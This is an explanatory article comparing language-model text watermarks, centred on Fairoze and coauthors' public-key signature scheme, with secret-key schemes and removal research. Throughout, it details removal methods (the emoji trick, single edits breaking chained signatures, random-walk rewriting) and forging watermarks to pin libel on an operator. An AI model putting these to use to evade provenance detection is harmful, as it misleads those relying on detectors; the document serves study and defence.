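# Jaiden Fairoze's public-key text watermark compared with secret-key schemes and removal attacks

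## Text watermarks and three secret-key schemes

A text watermark is a hidden pattern in a language model's output that lets software later recognise the text as machine-written. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Watermarking schemes change how the software makes this draw.

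They can do so only where the draw has several plausible outcomes, a freedom researchers measure as entropy. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks a model for the text of the Gettysburg Address. A correct answer matches every human copy word for word, so a detector that flagged it would also flag the human copies.

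Most schemes depend on a secret key, a random string that the model's operator keeps private. As *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) describes it, the key alters how the model samples tokens so that the text correlates with the key, and a detector with the same key tests for that correlation. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) instead embeds a digital signature that anyone can check with a public key.

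The two kinds of attack on a watermark are removal and forgery. Removal means changing a watermarked text so that the detector no longer flags it, as a student might do with an essay from a chatbot. Forgery means producing a text that the detector flags although the model did not write it, which could make the model's operator appear responsible for a scam message or a libel. Robustness is how much editing a text can undergo before the detector stops finding its watermark.

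### Green lists

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, make certain tokens more likely to be drawn. Before each draw, the software hashes the previous token, converting it into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same token. That number seeds a random split of the vocabulary into a green list, with a share γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest. The software then adds a bonus δ to the model's raw score for every green token and converts the scores into probabilities as usual. The bonus multiplies the odds of any green token against any red one by e^δ, about 7.4 for δ = 2.

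How much this changes the choice of token depends on the entropy at that position. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, if all tokens are equally likely, the chance of drawing a green one rises from 25% to 71%. If a single red token has a probability of 99.9% and green tokens share the remaining 0.1%, their chance rises only to about 0.7%, so the watermark rarely changes near-certain words. A cruder version, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues present as a proof of concept, bans red tokens outright and can make "Obama" unavailable after "Barack".

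Detection requires neither the model nor the prompt. The detector recomputes the green list at each position from the token before it, counts the green tokens G in a text of T tokens, and calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

A writer without access to the lists uses about γT green tokens, and z is the number of standard deviations by which a text's green-token count exceeds γT. Kirchenbauer and colleagues mostly set the detection threshold at z = 4, which unwatermarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000.

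Suppose T = 200 and γ = 0.25. Chance alone would give an average of 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1. A watermarked text with 90 green tokens scores z ≈ 6.5, and the detector flags it. If someone rewrites the text and 60 green tokens remain, the score falls to z ≈ 1.6, which about one human text in twenty would reach by chance. The detector flags texts with at least 75 green tokens, so removing 16 of the 40 surplus ones would have been enough to avoid detection.

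Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the scheme on the open model OPT-1.3B, using about 500 continuations of news text, roughly 200 tokens long, at each setting. With δ = 2 and γ = 0.25, the detector caught 99.4% of them at z = 4; with δ = 1, it caught 72.9%. It flagged no human text at either setting. The misses were mainly low-entropy passages, typically ones where the model reproduced memorised text.

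A larger δ strengthens the signal but moves the wording further from what the model would otherwise have produced. Because a given token always leads to the same green list, an observer who collects enough output can count which tokens follow which and reconstruct the lists.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues' basic scheme has no secret, so anyone with the hash function can run the detector. They also offer a "private mode" in which a secret key enters the hash. An operator can make the token lists harder to reconstruct by hashing several previous tokens together instead of one, but then a change to any of those tokens randomises every list that depends on it. With a window of five tokens, one edit randomises the lists at the next five positions. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a window of two or three.

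With a window of one, an edit can damage only two positions, its own and the next. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate a bad case for the version that bans red tokens, with half the vocabulary green. An attacker who has the lists changes 200 of 1,000 tokens, and each change turns two tokens red. That leaves 600 green tokens and z ≈ 6.3, still far above the threshold.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also ran an automated attack on the softer version, in which a smaller language model, T5-Large, replaced randomly chosen words. Replacing 10% of the tokens barely affected detection. Replacing 30% did much more damage, but it also tripled the text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model. The experiment assumes that the attacker's model is much weaker than the watermarked one. They defend this assumption by arguing that anyone with an equally good model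 would use that model instead. Much of the later dispute over removal concerns this assumption.

A simpler attack, which needs no second model, is to ask for an emoji after every word and then delete the emojis. The emojis seeded the green lists during generation, so without them the detector computes the wrong lists.

### Undetectable watermarks

In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) aimed to embed a watermark without noticeably changing the output. In their definition, a tester can send any prompts, choosing each based on earlier answers, to the original model and to a second system that is either the same model or its watermarked version. The watermark is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can identify the second system with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

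The survey *SoK* (2024) notes that any efficiently computable measure of quality must give the same results for text with and without the watermark, since a measure that differed would expose the watermark. The guarantee does not cover a tester with enough time to try every possible key, who would detect the watermark.

The construction first encodes tokens as bits. GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 tokens needs about 17 bits per token. The model's token probabilities determine the probability p that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far. The software takes a number u between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if u ≤ p, and 0 otherwise. When u is uniformly random, the bit is 1 with probability exactly p, the same as without a watermark.

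The watermark is detectable because a 1 tends to go with a small u and a 0 with a large one. A detector that can recompute the numbers gives each bit a score of ln(1/u) if it is 1 and ln(1/(1−u)) if it is 0. Unrelated text averages 1 per bit, while watermarked text averages 1 + ln 2 · H, where H is the entropy of the bit. The average is 1.69 for a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and 1.06 for one that is 99% certain.

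The scheme still needs numbers that the detector can recompute but that never repeat. If every response used the same numbers, a given prompt would always produce the same answer, and a tester would notice at once. Christ and colleagues generate the numbers with a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. Its inputs are the bit's position and a seed, which must differ between responses but be recoverable from the text alone.

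The scheme takes its seed from the response itself. The software samples the opening bits with ordinary randomness and measures their entropy by adding up −log₂ of each bit's probability. Once the sum reaches λ, a number that sets the security level, the opening had at most a 2^−λ chance of occurring, and it becomes the seed for everything after it. Two responses will therefore almost never share a seed. A response that never accumulates λ bits of entropy carries no watermark.

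The detector cannot repeat this sum because the probabilities depend on the prompt, and the detector has only the text. It therefore tries every possible opening as the seed and scores the rest of the text each time. A text of L bits has up to L candidate seeds, each with up to L bits to score, so the running time grows with the square of the length. A text of 200 tokens, or 3,400 bits, takes about 5.8 million evaluations of the function.

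Cropping off the opening would defeat this version. Christ and colleagues give another in which each completed block of text seeds the next, so any excerpt containing two consecutive whole blocks is enough for detection. The detector must search over both the position and the length of the seed, which raises the running time of the algorithm, as they write it, from quadratic to roughly cubic.

Christ and colleagues' proof covers excerpts of L bits that contain at least (8/ln 2) · λ√L bits of entropy. At λ = 128, a usual security level in cryptography, an excerpt must be at least about 2.2 million bits long, or some 128,000 tokens, to meet this requirement, even if every bit were a fair coin toss. The constants come from the proof, and a real detector might need less entropy, but they ran no experiments and leave open whether the requirement can be lowered.

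Their proof also covers only one response to one fixed prompt, whereas real users ask again, refine their prompts and paste pieces together. Cohen and colleagues call this adaptive prompting and show that a guarantee for a single prompt does not in general extend to it. They prove that the guarantee does extend for the block-by-block version of this scheme. However many prompts a user tries, the detector flags the final text with overwhelming probability, as long as one sufficiently high-entropy stretch of some response survives in it word for word.

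The argument relies on each seed being a block of text too improbable to appear twice. Different responses therefore use unrelated pseudorandom numbers, and one response doesn't help an attacker spoil another. An attacker who sends q prompts is at most about q times as likely to succeed as one who sends a single prompt. Since the chance of success with one prompt is negligible, the chance with q prompts is too.

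The detector needs a seeding block to survive word for word. One altered token in it gives the detector the wrong numbers for the whole block that follows, so light edits spread evenly through a text can erase the watermark. Christ and colleagues acknowledge that the emoji trick also works against their scheme. They also prove that no undetectable watermark can survive a user who can dictate the start of each response, because such a user can request the text one token at a time. They estimated that this would raise the cost of an 8,000-token text from $0.48 to about $960 at 2023 prices for GPT-4.

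### Robust distortion-free watermarks

Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, attribute the fragility of both earlier schemes to the way they compute random choices from the preceding text. An edit to that text corrupts the choices. Their own scheme fixes the random numbers in advance. The key is a long sequence of n random entries, which the operator shares with the detector. For each response, the software starts at a random point in the sequence and uses one entry per token, returning to the beginning if it reaches the end.

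In the strongest variant from Kuditipudi and colleagues, each entry of the key holds a random number ξ between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary, and the software outputs the token with the smallest value of −ln(ξ)/p, where p is that token's probability. Across random keys, each token is chosen with probability exactly p. A single response no longer than the key is therefore distortion-free in the strict sense that, averaged over keys, it follows the model's own distribution. For green lists, by comparison, they cite a 5–10% increase in perplexity at the mild setting δ = 1, γ = 0.25.

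The guarantee weakens when the operator produces many responses, because two of them may use overlapping parts of the key. To keep the distortion negligible, n must be much larger than the response length times the square of the number of responses, which is 10,000 for ten responses of 100 tokens.

The detector has no record of the starting point in the key, and the text may have gained or lost words since it was generated. The detector therefore compares blocks of the text with every stretch of the key and computes an alignment cost for each pair. The cost is low when the tokens in the text are the ones with high values of ξ. If an editor deletes the fifth word, a rigid comparison pairs every later token with the wrong key entry. The version that allows for edits can skip a token or a key entry, so it recovers the match from the sixth word on.

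The detector runs a permutation test to decide whether the lowest alignment cost is low enough to indicate a watermark. It draws fresh random keys, finds the lowest cost for each, and counts how many align with the text at least as well as the real key. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by the number of random keys plus one. If none of 999 random keys does as well, p = 0.001. The p-value is valid for any text written without the key, because the real key is then just another random key. The z-score for green lists lacks this guarantee because it treats each token as a separate trial. A human text that often repeats a word pair that happens to count as green can cross the threshold unless the detector counts each pair only once.

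The 2023 experiments used small models. On OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, 35 tokens were enough for detection at p ≤ 0.01 even after random substitutions, insertions or deletions had corrupted 40–50% of the tokens. The watermark remained detectable from 50 tokens after machine translation into French or Russian and back, though for Russian only the edit-cost variant stayed below p = 0.05.

These figures are medians over 500 texts, so "reliable" detection at a median p-value of 0.01 means only that a detector using that threshold catches at least half of the texts. Replacing tokens with random ones also turns prose into nonsense, so the 40–50% figure is a better measure of the alignment method than of resistance to an attacker who needs readable text. Kuditipudi and colleagues observe that the translations often left large chunks of the original wording intact. They did not systematically check whether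 the translations preserved the meaning, and they warn that other forms of automated paraphrase might be far more effective at removing the watermark.

The test on Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, is closer to how people use chatbots, and its results were weaker. The detector found only about 25% of the responses at p ≤ 0.01, and fewer after translation. The median response was around 100 tokens long. The low detection rate is mostly due to low entropy, which Kuditipudi and colleagues measure as one minus the average probability of the tokens in the text. This was 0.28 for Alpaca-7B, compared with 0.59 for LLaMA-7B and 0.67 for OPT-1.3B. Green lists with δ = 2 did better on the same task, largely because their bias pushes the model towards less predictable wording, which a distortion-free scheme cannot do.

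Making the watermark robust to edits slows detection, which takes time proportional to the length of the key. With a key of 10,000 entries and a text of 100 tokens, a single alignment with the strongest variant took 3.2 seconds on a laptop. Kuditipudi and colleagues used 256 entries for most of their experiments and recommend a key of about that size in practice. But a key with 256 starting points allows at most 256 different answers to the same prompt. Wang and Shang (2025), in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, criticise the approach for its limited variety and slow detection.

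### When the key becomes public

Kuditipudi and colleagues judge that, while the key stays secret, their own watermark is harder to remove and that of Christ and colleagues is harder to forge, because the latter's outputs look exactly like the original model's and an attacker learns nothing usable from them. Publishing the key would remove the resistance to forgery in all three schemes.

Each detector uses the same key as the embedding software, so anyone who has the key can forge the watermark. A forger who has the hash function for the green lists can look up the list at every word and choose green synonyms. In the invented example, 75 green tokens out of 200 would be enough to pass detection, and the forger could write them on any subject without a language model. For the other two schemes, a forger can run the embedding procedure on a freely available model, and the detector will attribute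 the result to the operator who published the key.

Christ and colleagues correctly point out that an operator can publish the key without reducing text quality, but their guarantee against false positives covers only text produced independently of the key. The permutation test of Kuditipudi and colleagues and the z-score depend on the same condition, and a forger who has the key deliberately writes text that violates it.

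Publishing the key also makes the watermark easier to remove, because anyone can then edit a text and rerun the detector until it no longer flags the text. An operator can instead keep the key on a server and let the public submit texts for checking. Kirchenbauer and colleagues warn that the operator would then have to monitor access to stop an attacker from repeatedly submitting slightly altered versions of a text.

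## Fairoze and coauthors' public-key scheme

Jaiden Fairoze is a computer scientist whose 2026 doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, *Security, Privacy, and Provenance for Generative AI*, applies cryptography to generative AI. Fairoze and five coauthors, including dissertation adviser Sanjam Garg, released *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* as a preprint in October 2023 and published a journal version in January 2025.

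Fairoze and coauthors give two reasons why a detection service run by the model's operator is not enough. The first is privacy, since someone who wants to know whether a language model wrote a summary of their medical records may not want to send the summary to the company that runs the model. The second is a conflict of interest, since a court that has to decide whether a company's model wrote some inappropriate text can't reasonably leave the test to the company.

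Fairoze and colleagues use a digital signature, a string that the operator computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature against the message with the matching public key. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing many signed messages. The scheme signs a short piece of the model's output and hides the signature in the text that follows. They call the piece and its signature a message-signature pair.

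### Embedding and detecting a signature

During setup, the operator generates the two keys and a random string r, and publishes r with the public key. Every hash in the scheme includes r in its input, so nobody without the public key can predict the hashes.

The model first writes a block of ℓ tokens, t, in the ordinary way. The software hashes this block and signs the hash:

σ = Sign(H₁(r ‖ t))

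Here ‖ means joining strings end to end. The signature σ is a string of bits, which the software must then encode in the rest of the text.

The software cannot reliably embed bits of the signature σ in low-entropy passages. After "Tyrannosaurus", for example, the model will almost certainly write "Rex", whatever bit the software needs to embed there. The software therefore first passes σ through an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits so that a decoder can recover σ even if up to γ of the embedded bits are wrong.

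The redundancy gives the encoded signature a regular structure, which could show up in the text as a pattern. To hide it, the software combines the encoded signature with a second hash of the same block:

c = H₂(r ‖ t) ⊕ Encode(σ)

The symbol ⊕ means flipping each bit of the encoded signature wherever the hash has a 1. The result looks random, but anyone who has t and r can compute the hash again and undo the flips. (The caption to the paper's diagram swaps the two hashes. The order here follows the algorithms.)

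The software embeds c by rejection sampling. It draws the next ℓ tokens from the model, hashes them with a third function, H₃, and keeps them if the hash equals the next bit of c. Otherwise it discards them and draws again. On average, half the candidates pass, so a bit takes about two attempts. The software can also embed β bits per block, which takes about 2^β attempts. If it reaches a set number of attempts without a match, it keeps the closest candidate and accepts an error, provided it has not already used the γ errors the code can correct.

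H₃ hashes the candidate block together with all the earlier signature-carrying blocks of the same pair and the bits embedded so far. This chaining is meant to hinder forgery, but it also makes the watermark much more fragile.

The detector has only the text, r and the public key. It takes the first ℓ tokens as a possible message, recomputes the bits from the blocks after it, removes the mask, decodes the result and checks the signature. If the signature is invalid, the detector moves one token along and tries again. It flags the text as soon as one signature verifies.

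Implemented exactly as printed, the pseudocode would fail after any deliberate error. The embedding algorithm adds the intended bits to its running record, while the detector adds the bits it recomputes. After one error, the two records differ, and so do all later hashes. A formula in the paper's appendix avoids the problem by chaining only the text blocks.

### The four guarantees

Theorem 3.1 describes the scheme by the four quantities (ℓ, ℓ + ℓ·λ_c, 2(ℓ + ℓ·λ_c), exp(−Ω(α))), where λ_c is the number of bits in c. The proof assumes one bit per block and treats the hash functions as perfectly random, a common simplification in cryptography.

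Someone who has the public key and any feasible number of genuine outputs cannot forge a text that the detector flags unless it shares at least ℓ consecutive tokens with one of those outputs. Without such a shared stretch, the text's signed block would be new, and a valid signature on it would break the underlying signature scheme. For the same reason, ordinary human writing will never set off the detector in practice.

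The second is the length at which detection becomes practically certain. An unedited output of at least ℓ + ℓ·λ_c tokens has room for one complete pair, and the detector will find it. A shorter output carries no watermark, whereas the evidence for a green-list watermark builds up with each token.

The third is robustness: the detector will still flag the text if 2(ℓ + ℓ·λ_c) consecutive tokens survive unchanged, however the rest is edited. The software lays pairs end to end, so any stretch twice the length of a pair must contain a whole pair. This guarantee covers one response to one prompt. Cohen and colleagues proved that the undetectable scheme stays robust when users send many prompts, but they proved only the single-prompt case for Fairoze and coauthors' scheme.

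The quantity α limits the distortion. The scheme assumes each block of ℓ tokens has at least α bits of min-entropy, meaning no block has a probability above 2^−α. The hash then divides the possible blocks into two groups of almost equal total probability. Picking a group at random and drawing a block from it gives nearly the same distribution as drawing a block directly, and the difference shrinks exponentially as α grows.

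The watermark is distortion-free only to people who lack the public key. Anyone who has the key can run the detector and tell watermarked text from ordinary output. This is unavoidable in a public scheme and does not lower the text's quality as readers judge it.

A larger problem is how much entropy the proof requires. With α = 10, its bound allows a split as uneven as 45% to 55%, and cryptographers would want α closer to 128. The tests used blocks of 16 or 32 characters. A 16-character block would need eight bits per character to reach 128, but even a character chosen at random from the 95 printable ones on a standard keyboard carries only 6.6 bits. The theorem therefore gives no cryptographic assurance that text is undistorted with the shorter blocks, and the evidence for that is experimental.

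An operator could instead measure entropy as the model writes and end the signed block once the block has enough, as the undetectable scheme does with its seeds. The detector would then have to search over block lengths as well as positions. Fairoze and colleagues note that doing the same for the signature-carrying blocks would make the search exponentially longer.

### Length, quality and speed

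The quality tests used Mistral 7B, an open model, with prompts from the news-like part of C4, a large collection of web text. Each output carried one pair. The signatures were 328 bits long, or 360 with a code that corrects two errors. The implementation counts ℓ in characters because software that splits text into tokens does not always split the same string the same way.

*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* gives a formula for the average number of characters that the model must generate to embed λ bits:

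E = 2^β · (λ/β) · ℓ

For ℓ = 16, β = 2 and λ = 328, the signature needs 164 blocks of 16 characters, and each block takes four attempts on average. The model generates 4 × 164 × 16 = 10,496 characters, and the software discards three quarters of them. The finished text has 2,624 characters that carry the signature, plus 16 for the signed block. Error correction raises λ to 360 and the number of generated characters to 11,520.

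| ℓ (characters) | β (bits per block) | Characters generated | Signature length in finished text, by the formula | Reported length of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 10,496 | 5,248 characters | about 1,000 tokens |
| 16 | 2 | 10,496 | 2,624 characters | about 1,000 tokens |
| 32 | 2 | 20,992 | 5,248 characters | about 2,000 tokens |

The reported text lengths do not match the formula. Embedding two bits per block instead of one should halve the length, yet both settings with ℓ = 16 produced about 1,000 tokens. All three reported lengths would fit a text with one block per bit, at about five characters per token. The running times are also inconsistent. According to the main text, runs with ℓ = 16 took about twice as long as those with ℓ = 32, but the formula and the caption to the results chart indicate the reverse.

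Even the shortest pair is about ten times as long as the median Alpaca-7B response that Kuditipudi and colleagues tested, which was around 100 tokens. In their tests, Fairoze and colleagues prevented the model from ending its answer before the signature was complete. An operator could not do this when a user asked a short question. Fairoze and colleagues name length as one of the two main barriers to general use.

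Fairoze and coauthors suggest that an operator could shorten the text by embedding more bits per block, though this takes more computation. By the formula, β = 4 would reduce the signature to 1,312 characters and double the work to 20,992. There is a limit to how short the text can get, because it must contain at least about 328 bits of entropy to carry 328 random-looking bits without distortion.

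Another suggested saving, for texts that carry several pairs, is to use the end of one signature as the signed block of the next. This saves only one block per additional pair, or 16 characters out of 5,264 at ℓ = 16 and β = 1.

Fairoze and colleagues measured quality by asking GPT-4 Turbo to score completions from 0 to 100, using 250 prompts for each setting. They compared their scheme with the undetectable scheme of Christ and colleagues and with ordinary output. The mean scores all fell between 27 and 40, scores varied widely within each group, and no method did significantly better than the others. This is reasonable evidence that the watermark does no obvious damage, but weak evidence that it is distortion-free. Distortion-freeness requires that no efficient test can tell watermarked text from ordinary output, and this experiment used only one judge, whose scores for ordinary text were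 also low and scattered.

Generating text took longer with the watermark than without one, but about half as long as with the undetectable scheme, which spends most of its extra time converting tokens into bits. Allowing two errors also made generation times more consistent, because the software no longer got stuck searching for a match in predictable passages.

Detection took about 0.01 seconds, compared with 10 to 10,000 seconds for the undetectable scheme. This comparison is unfair because the public-key detector was given the pair's starting position, while the other detector had to search for its seed. If the public-key detector had to try each starting position, its running time would grow in proportion to the text's length, which is still slower growth than the undetectable scheme's quadratic search. At 0.01 seconds per position, searching a 10,000-character text for a 5,264-character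 pair would take up to 47 seconds, which is still practical.

### Removal by a single edit

Fairoze and colleagues aimed only for what they call weak robustness, citing a proof that strong robustness is impossible in general. They acknowledge that an unrestricted attacker can easily destroy the watermark, which is also clear from the algorithms.

If an editor changes one word in the tenth block of a 360-block signature, with one bit per block, the change affects the hash for that block and every later one. The detector then recomputes 351 bits that are unrelated to the originals. About 175 of them will be wrong by chance, and the error-correcting code can fix only two. The embedding software may already have used those two corrections on predictable passages. Only an edit in the last few blocks has a good chance of leaving the signature readable.

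An edit to the signed block does even more damage, since it changes both the message and the mask. Adding or removing a character is just as bad because it shifts the boundaries of all later blocks, so changing "color" to "colour" near the start of a pair would destroy the pair.

A longer text can carry several pairs, and the detector needs only one of them. An attacker must make at least one edit per pair, or roughly one for every 1,000 tokens at the shortest setting, and can use the public detector to find where each intact pair begins. Light proofreading could also remove the watermark by accident.

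Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) also point out, in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, that changing a single bit of the signed block makes verification fail in a scheme of this type. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, likewise call the scheme weakly robust because an unbroken span of the text has to survive.

In an appendix, Fairoze and colleagues propose using a stronger error-correcting code to encode the message and signature together. They write that if the code tolerated 10% errors, the watermark would withstand the replacement of 10% of the words. That would not hold for the current scheme, because chaining turns one replaced word into hundreds of wrong bits. Even without chaining, each replaced word would spoil a whole block. If a block contained three words, replacing 10% of words at random would affect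 about 27% of blocks.

### How much of the text the signature protects

The appendix also explains why the hashes are chained. If H₃ hashed each block separately, an attacker could take a genuine output and replace any block with different words that hash to the same bit, without changing the rest. With one bit per block, finding a replacement would take about two attempts. The attacker could repeat this until every block after the signed one was new, and the signature would still verify.

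Fairoze and colleagues write that chaining makes this attack "more difficult", and it does prevent an attacker from changing a passage in the middle while keeping what follows. It does not prevent an attacker from rewriting everything after the signed block from left to right. The string r is public, and the attacker can recover the bits of c from the genuine output, then run the same rejection sampling as the operator with any freely available model and any prompt. The attacker has to generate as much text as the operator, about 10,496 characters at ℓ = 16 and β = 2.

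This does not contradict the theorem. Under Definition 2.9, a text counts as a forgery only if it shares no stretch of ℓ tokens with any genuine output, and Lemma 3.4 proves that producing a forgery is infeasible. (In the journal version these are Definition 8 and Lemma 3.) A rewritten text that keeps the signed block shares one such stretch, so the proof does not apply. In the implementation, the stretch can be as short as 16 characters, the length of "According to the". If the operator's model had once produced a signed block with those words, anyone could write a libel that began with them and passed the public test.

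That conclusion is an interpretation of the definition and the lemma. The paper describes stronger protection, stating that a forged text must contain "an overwhelming portion of tokens from genuine watermarked text". But at ℓ = 16 and one bit per block, the proof requires only 16 characters out of 5,264, or 0.3%. Lin and colleagues describe the protection more narrowly, saying that verification establishes only that the first block exactly matches one the operator signed.

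An operator could make a forger copy more genuine text by signing a longer opening block, and Fairoze and colleagues note that their construction can be adapted to require a longer overlap. But the pair would grow by the same amount, and the part that carries the signature would still be unprotected.

These limits weaken both uses that Fairoze and colleagues propose for a public watermark. One is to prove that a text came from a credible source, but a valid signature authenticates only the opening block. The other is to let an operator refute an accusation that its model wrote a text by showing that the text lacks the watermark, but a single edit can remove the watermark, so its absence is poor evidence. The security model also assumes that the operator honestly watermarks every output, and a public detector cannot show whether the operator switched the watermark off.

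## Watermarks in the Sand and removal by rewriting

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) contains the proof that Fairoze and colleagues cite when they rule out strong robustness. A watermark is strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without clearly lowering the text's quality. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as edits to a small share of the words. Zhang and colleagues proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions about what the attacker can do. The attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of the scheme, and may have a much weaker model than the watermarked one.

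### Equal quality instead of equal meaning

Earlier removal attacks mostly tried to reword a text while preserving its meaning. Zhang and colleagues argue that most attackers do not need to preserve the meaning. In a talk on the result, *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking* (2023), coauthor Boaz Barak gave the example of a student who asks a chatbot for an essay. The student only wants an A, so a different essay that would get the same grade works just as well.

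The theorem needs this freedom because a scheme could hide its signal in choices the prompt leaves to the model, such as the names of a story's characters. An attacker who had to keep the names might never be able to remove the signal. If the prompt fixed the names, neither the scheme nor the attacker could vary them. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a function Q(x, y), between 0 and 1, to score how well each answer y suits the prompt x. An attack succeeds if the detector does not flag the new text and the text scores at least as high as the original. Where facts matter, as in a summary of a medical record, Q has to penalise changes to them, which leaves fewer acceptable answers for both the scheme and the attacker.

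### What the attacker needs

One assumption is that the attacker has a quality oracle, a black box that returns Q for any answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that checking an answer is no harder than writing one, so the watermarked model could grade the answers. In *Watermarking in the Sand*, a plain-language account of the proof, Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) add that a grade is only a number or a yes or no. That is too little text to carry a watermark, so watermarking the grader's output would not help.

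The other assumption concerns a perturbation oracle, which returns a randomly altered version of an answer. The proof holds even if many of these versions are worse than the original, as long as the chance of preserving quality never falls below a fixed minimum, ε_pert.

With both oracles, the attacker can alter the text repeatedly, keeping a change only if the result scores at least as high as the original. This is a random walk through a network of acceptable answers, where a link means that a single alteration turns one answer into another. For the attack to work, every answer must be reachable from every other, possibly through many steps, and the walk must not be locked into a regular cycle.

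### Why the walk escapes detection

Such a walk resembles shuffling a deck of cards. After enough shuffles, the order of the cards is almost unrelated to their starting order. Mathematicians then say the walk has mixed, and they call the number of steps this takes the mixing time.

Once the walk has mixed, the chance of ending at a particular answer depends on the prompt, the perturbation oracle and the quality threshold. The key can affect where the walk ends only through the original text, which sets the threshold.

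Zhang and colleagues define the false-positive rate, ε_pos, as an upper limit on the chance that the detector flags a fixed text when the operator draws the key at random. If the rate is 1%, at least 99% of keys leave any given text unflagged. The text at the end of the walk is nearly independent of the key, so the detector fails to flag it with probability close to 1 − ε_pos, or 99% in this example.

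The simpler version of the theorem guarantees only about half of this, (1 − ε_pos)/2. It assumes only that the walk mixes among answers of at least median quality, and up to half of the watermarked outputs may start below the median. With a false-positive rate of 10% and an oracle that preserves quality half the time, the guarantee is about 45%. An extended version approaches the full 1 − ε_pos by assuming that the walk also mixes at lower quality thresholds.

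The number of alterations grows in proportion to the mixing time divided by ε_pert. A standard result limits the mixing time to the order of

1/(1 − g) · log(1/(π_min · ε_dist))

Here π_min is the probability of the least likely answer once the walk has mixed, and ε_dist is how far from fully mixed the walk may be when the attacker stops. The quantity g, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly the influence of the starting text fades. The number of steps needed depends mainly on g and less on the number of possible texts. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^901 texts of 200 tokens, but if all were equally likely, ln(1/π_min) would be only about 2,075. The space of real texts is far too large to calculate g.

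### Public keys and prompts with one answer

The proof holds even if the operator keeps the key secret and changes the inner workings of the model, and the detector sees the prompt as well as the text. A public key can only help the attacker, since the attacker can ignore it and take the same walk, so the theorem covers both kinds of scheme. For a signature-based watermark, false positives are practically impossible, so the limit of 1 − ε_pos is practically 1.

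Some prompts have only one good answer, such as a request to solve linear equations and present the solution in a fixed format. The walk then cannot reach another good answer, but the model cannot embed a watermark either, as with the Gettysburg Address. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their assumption should hold wherever watermarking is feasible. This conclusion is disputable, because a prompt can have many good answers that small, acceptable changes do not connect.

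### The experiment on Llama 2

Zhang and colleagues tested a version of the attack on the open model Llama2-7B, which wrote 200-token continuations of news articles. A smaller model proposed changes to short passages, and other models checked the results. They attacked green lists, the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues, and Unigram, a variant of green lists designed to withstand more editing.

| Scheme | Average z-score before | Average z-score after | Average p-value after | GPT-4 judge score |
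|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green lists | 6.24 | 1.63 | 0.19 | −0.09 |
| Unigram | 8.21 | 1.46 | 0.21 | −0.08 |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | 3.54 | 0.75 | 0.31 | −0.07 |

All three average z-scores ended below 1.645, the score that 5% of unwatermarked texts would exceed by chance. But if the walks had fully mixed, the average z-score would be near 0 and the average p-value near 0.5. Zhang and colleagues made the walks just long enough to push the average p-value above 0.05. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of editing can defeat the detectors, but it does not show that the walks mix on real text.

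GPT-4, which took no part in the attack, compared each attacked text with its original. It scored +1 for a strong preference for the attacked text, −1 for a strong preference for the original and 0 for anything else. A score of −0.09 means strong preferences for the original were about nine percentage points more common than strong preferences for the attacked text. Because slight preferences count as 0, mild damage hardly affects the score. The averages also cover only successful attacks, so they don't show how often attempts failed. In one published example, the attacked version of an essay opens with "This popularly believed scholarly statement sparks a heated scholarly debate".

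As a control, Zhang and colleagues had the smaller model write 40 continuations alone. GPT-4 strongly preferred the Llama 2 text every time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had tested only weak attackers, arguing that anyone with an equally good model would use that model instead. This result weakens their argument, because the attack worked even though the rewriting model was far worse than the watermarked one. However, part of the vetting relied on GPT-3.5, which could have written the articles without Llama 2.

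### Testing the assumptions

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) examined both assumptions on a larger scale. They used 270 watermarked education, journalism and creative writing texts from Llama-3.1-70B, a much stronger model. The watermarks were green lists and two newer schemes, SIR and Adaptive, which take account of the meaning of the preceding text. The attacks made seven kinds of change, from single words to whole documents, over 100 to 1,000 steps.

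To test mixing, Harel-Canada and colleagues took two answers to the same prompt, altered one of them repeatedly and asked a language model which of the two the result came from. If the walk had mixed, the model would do no better than chance. Llama-3.1-70B identified the correct answer in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and two other models did so in the rest. The researchers also ran 54 harder tests, with 500 sentence rewrites and very specific prompts that made the two original answers very similar. Llama failed 13 of these, but the strongest model, o3-mini-high, failed none.

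These results are strong evidence that the walks had not mixed, but much weaker evidence that the watermarks survived, because a text can keep its outline and examples long after its wording has changed. In one difficult case, an essay on space exploration still discussed NASA's Artemis programme and helium-3, as its original did, after 108 sentence rewrites. A green-list detector counts tokens and does not measure such content, so a watermark can be removed without mixing, although mixing would guarantee removal. In the removal tests, sentence rewrites defeated the detector in about half of all cases, averaged over the three schemes, although the origin of the texts remained identifiable.

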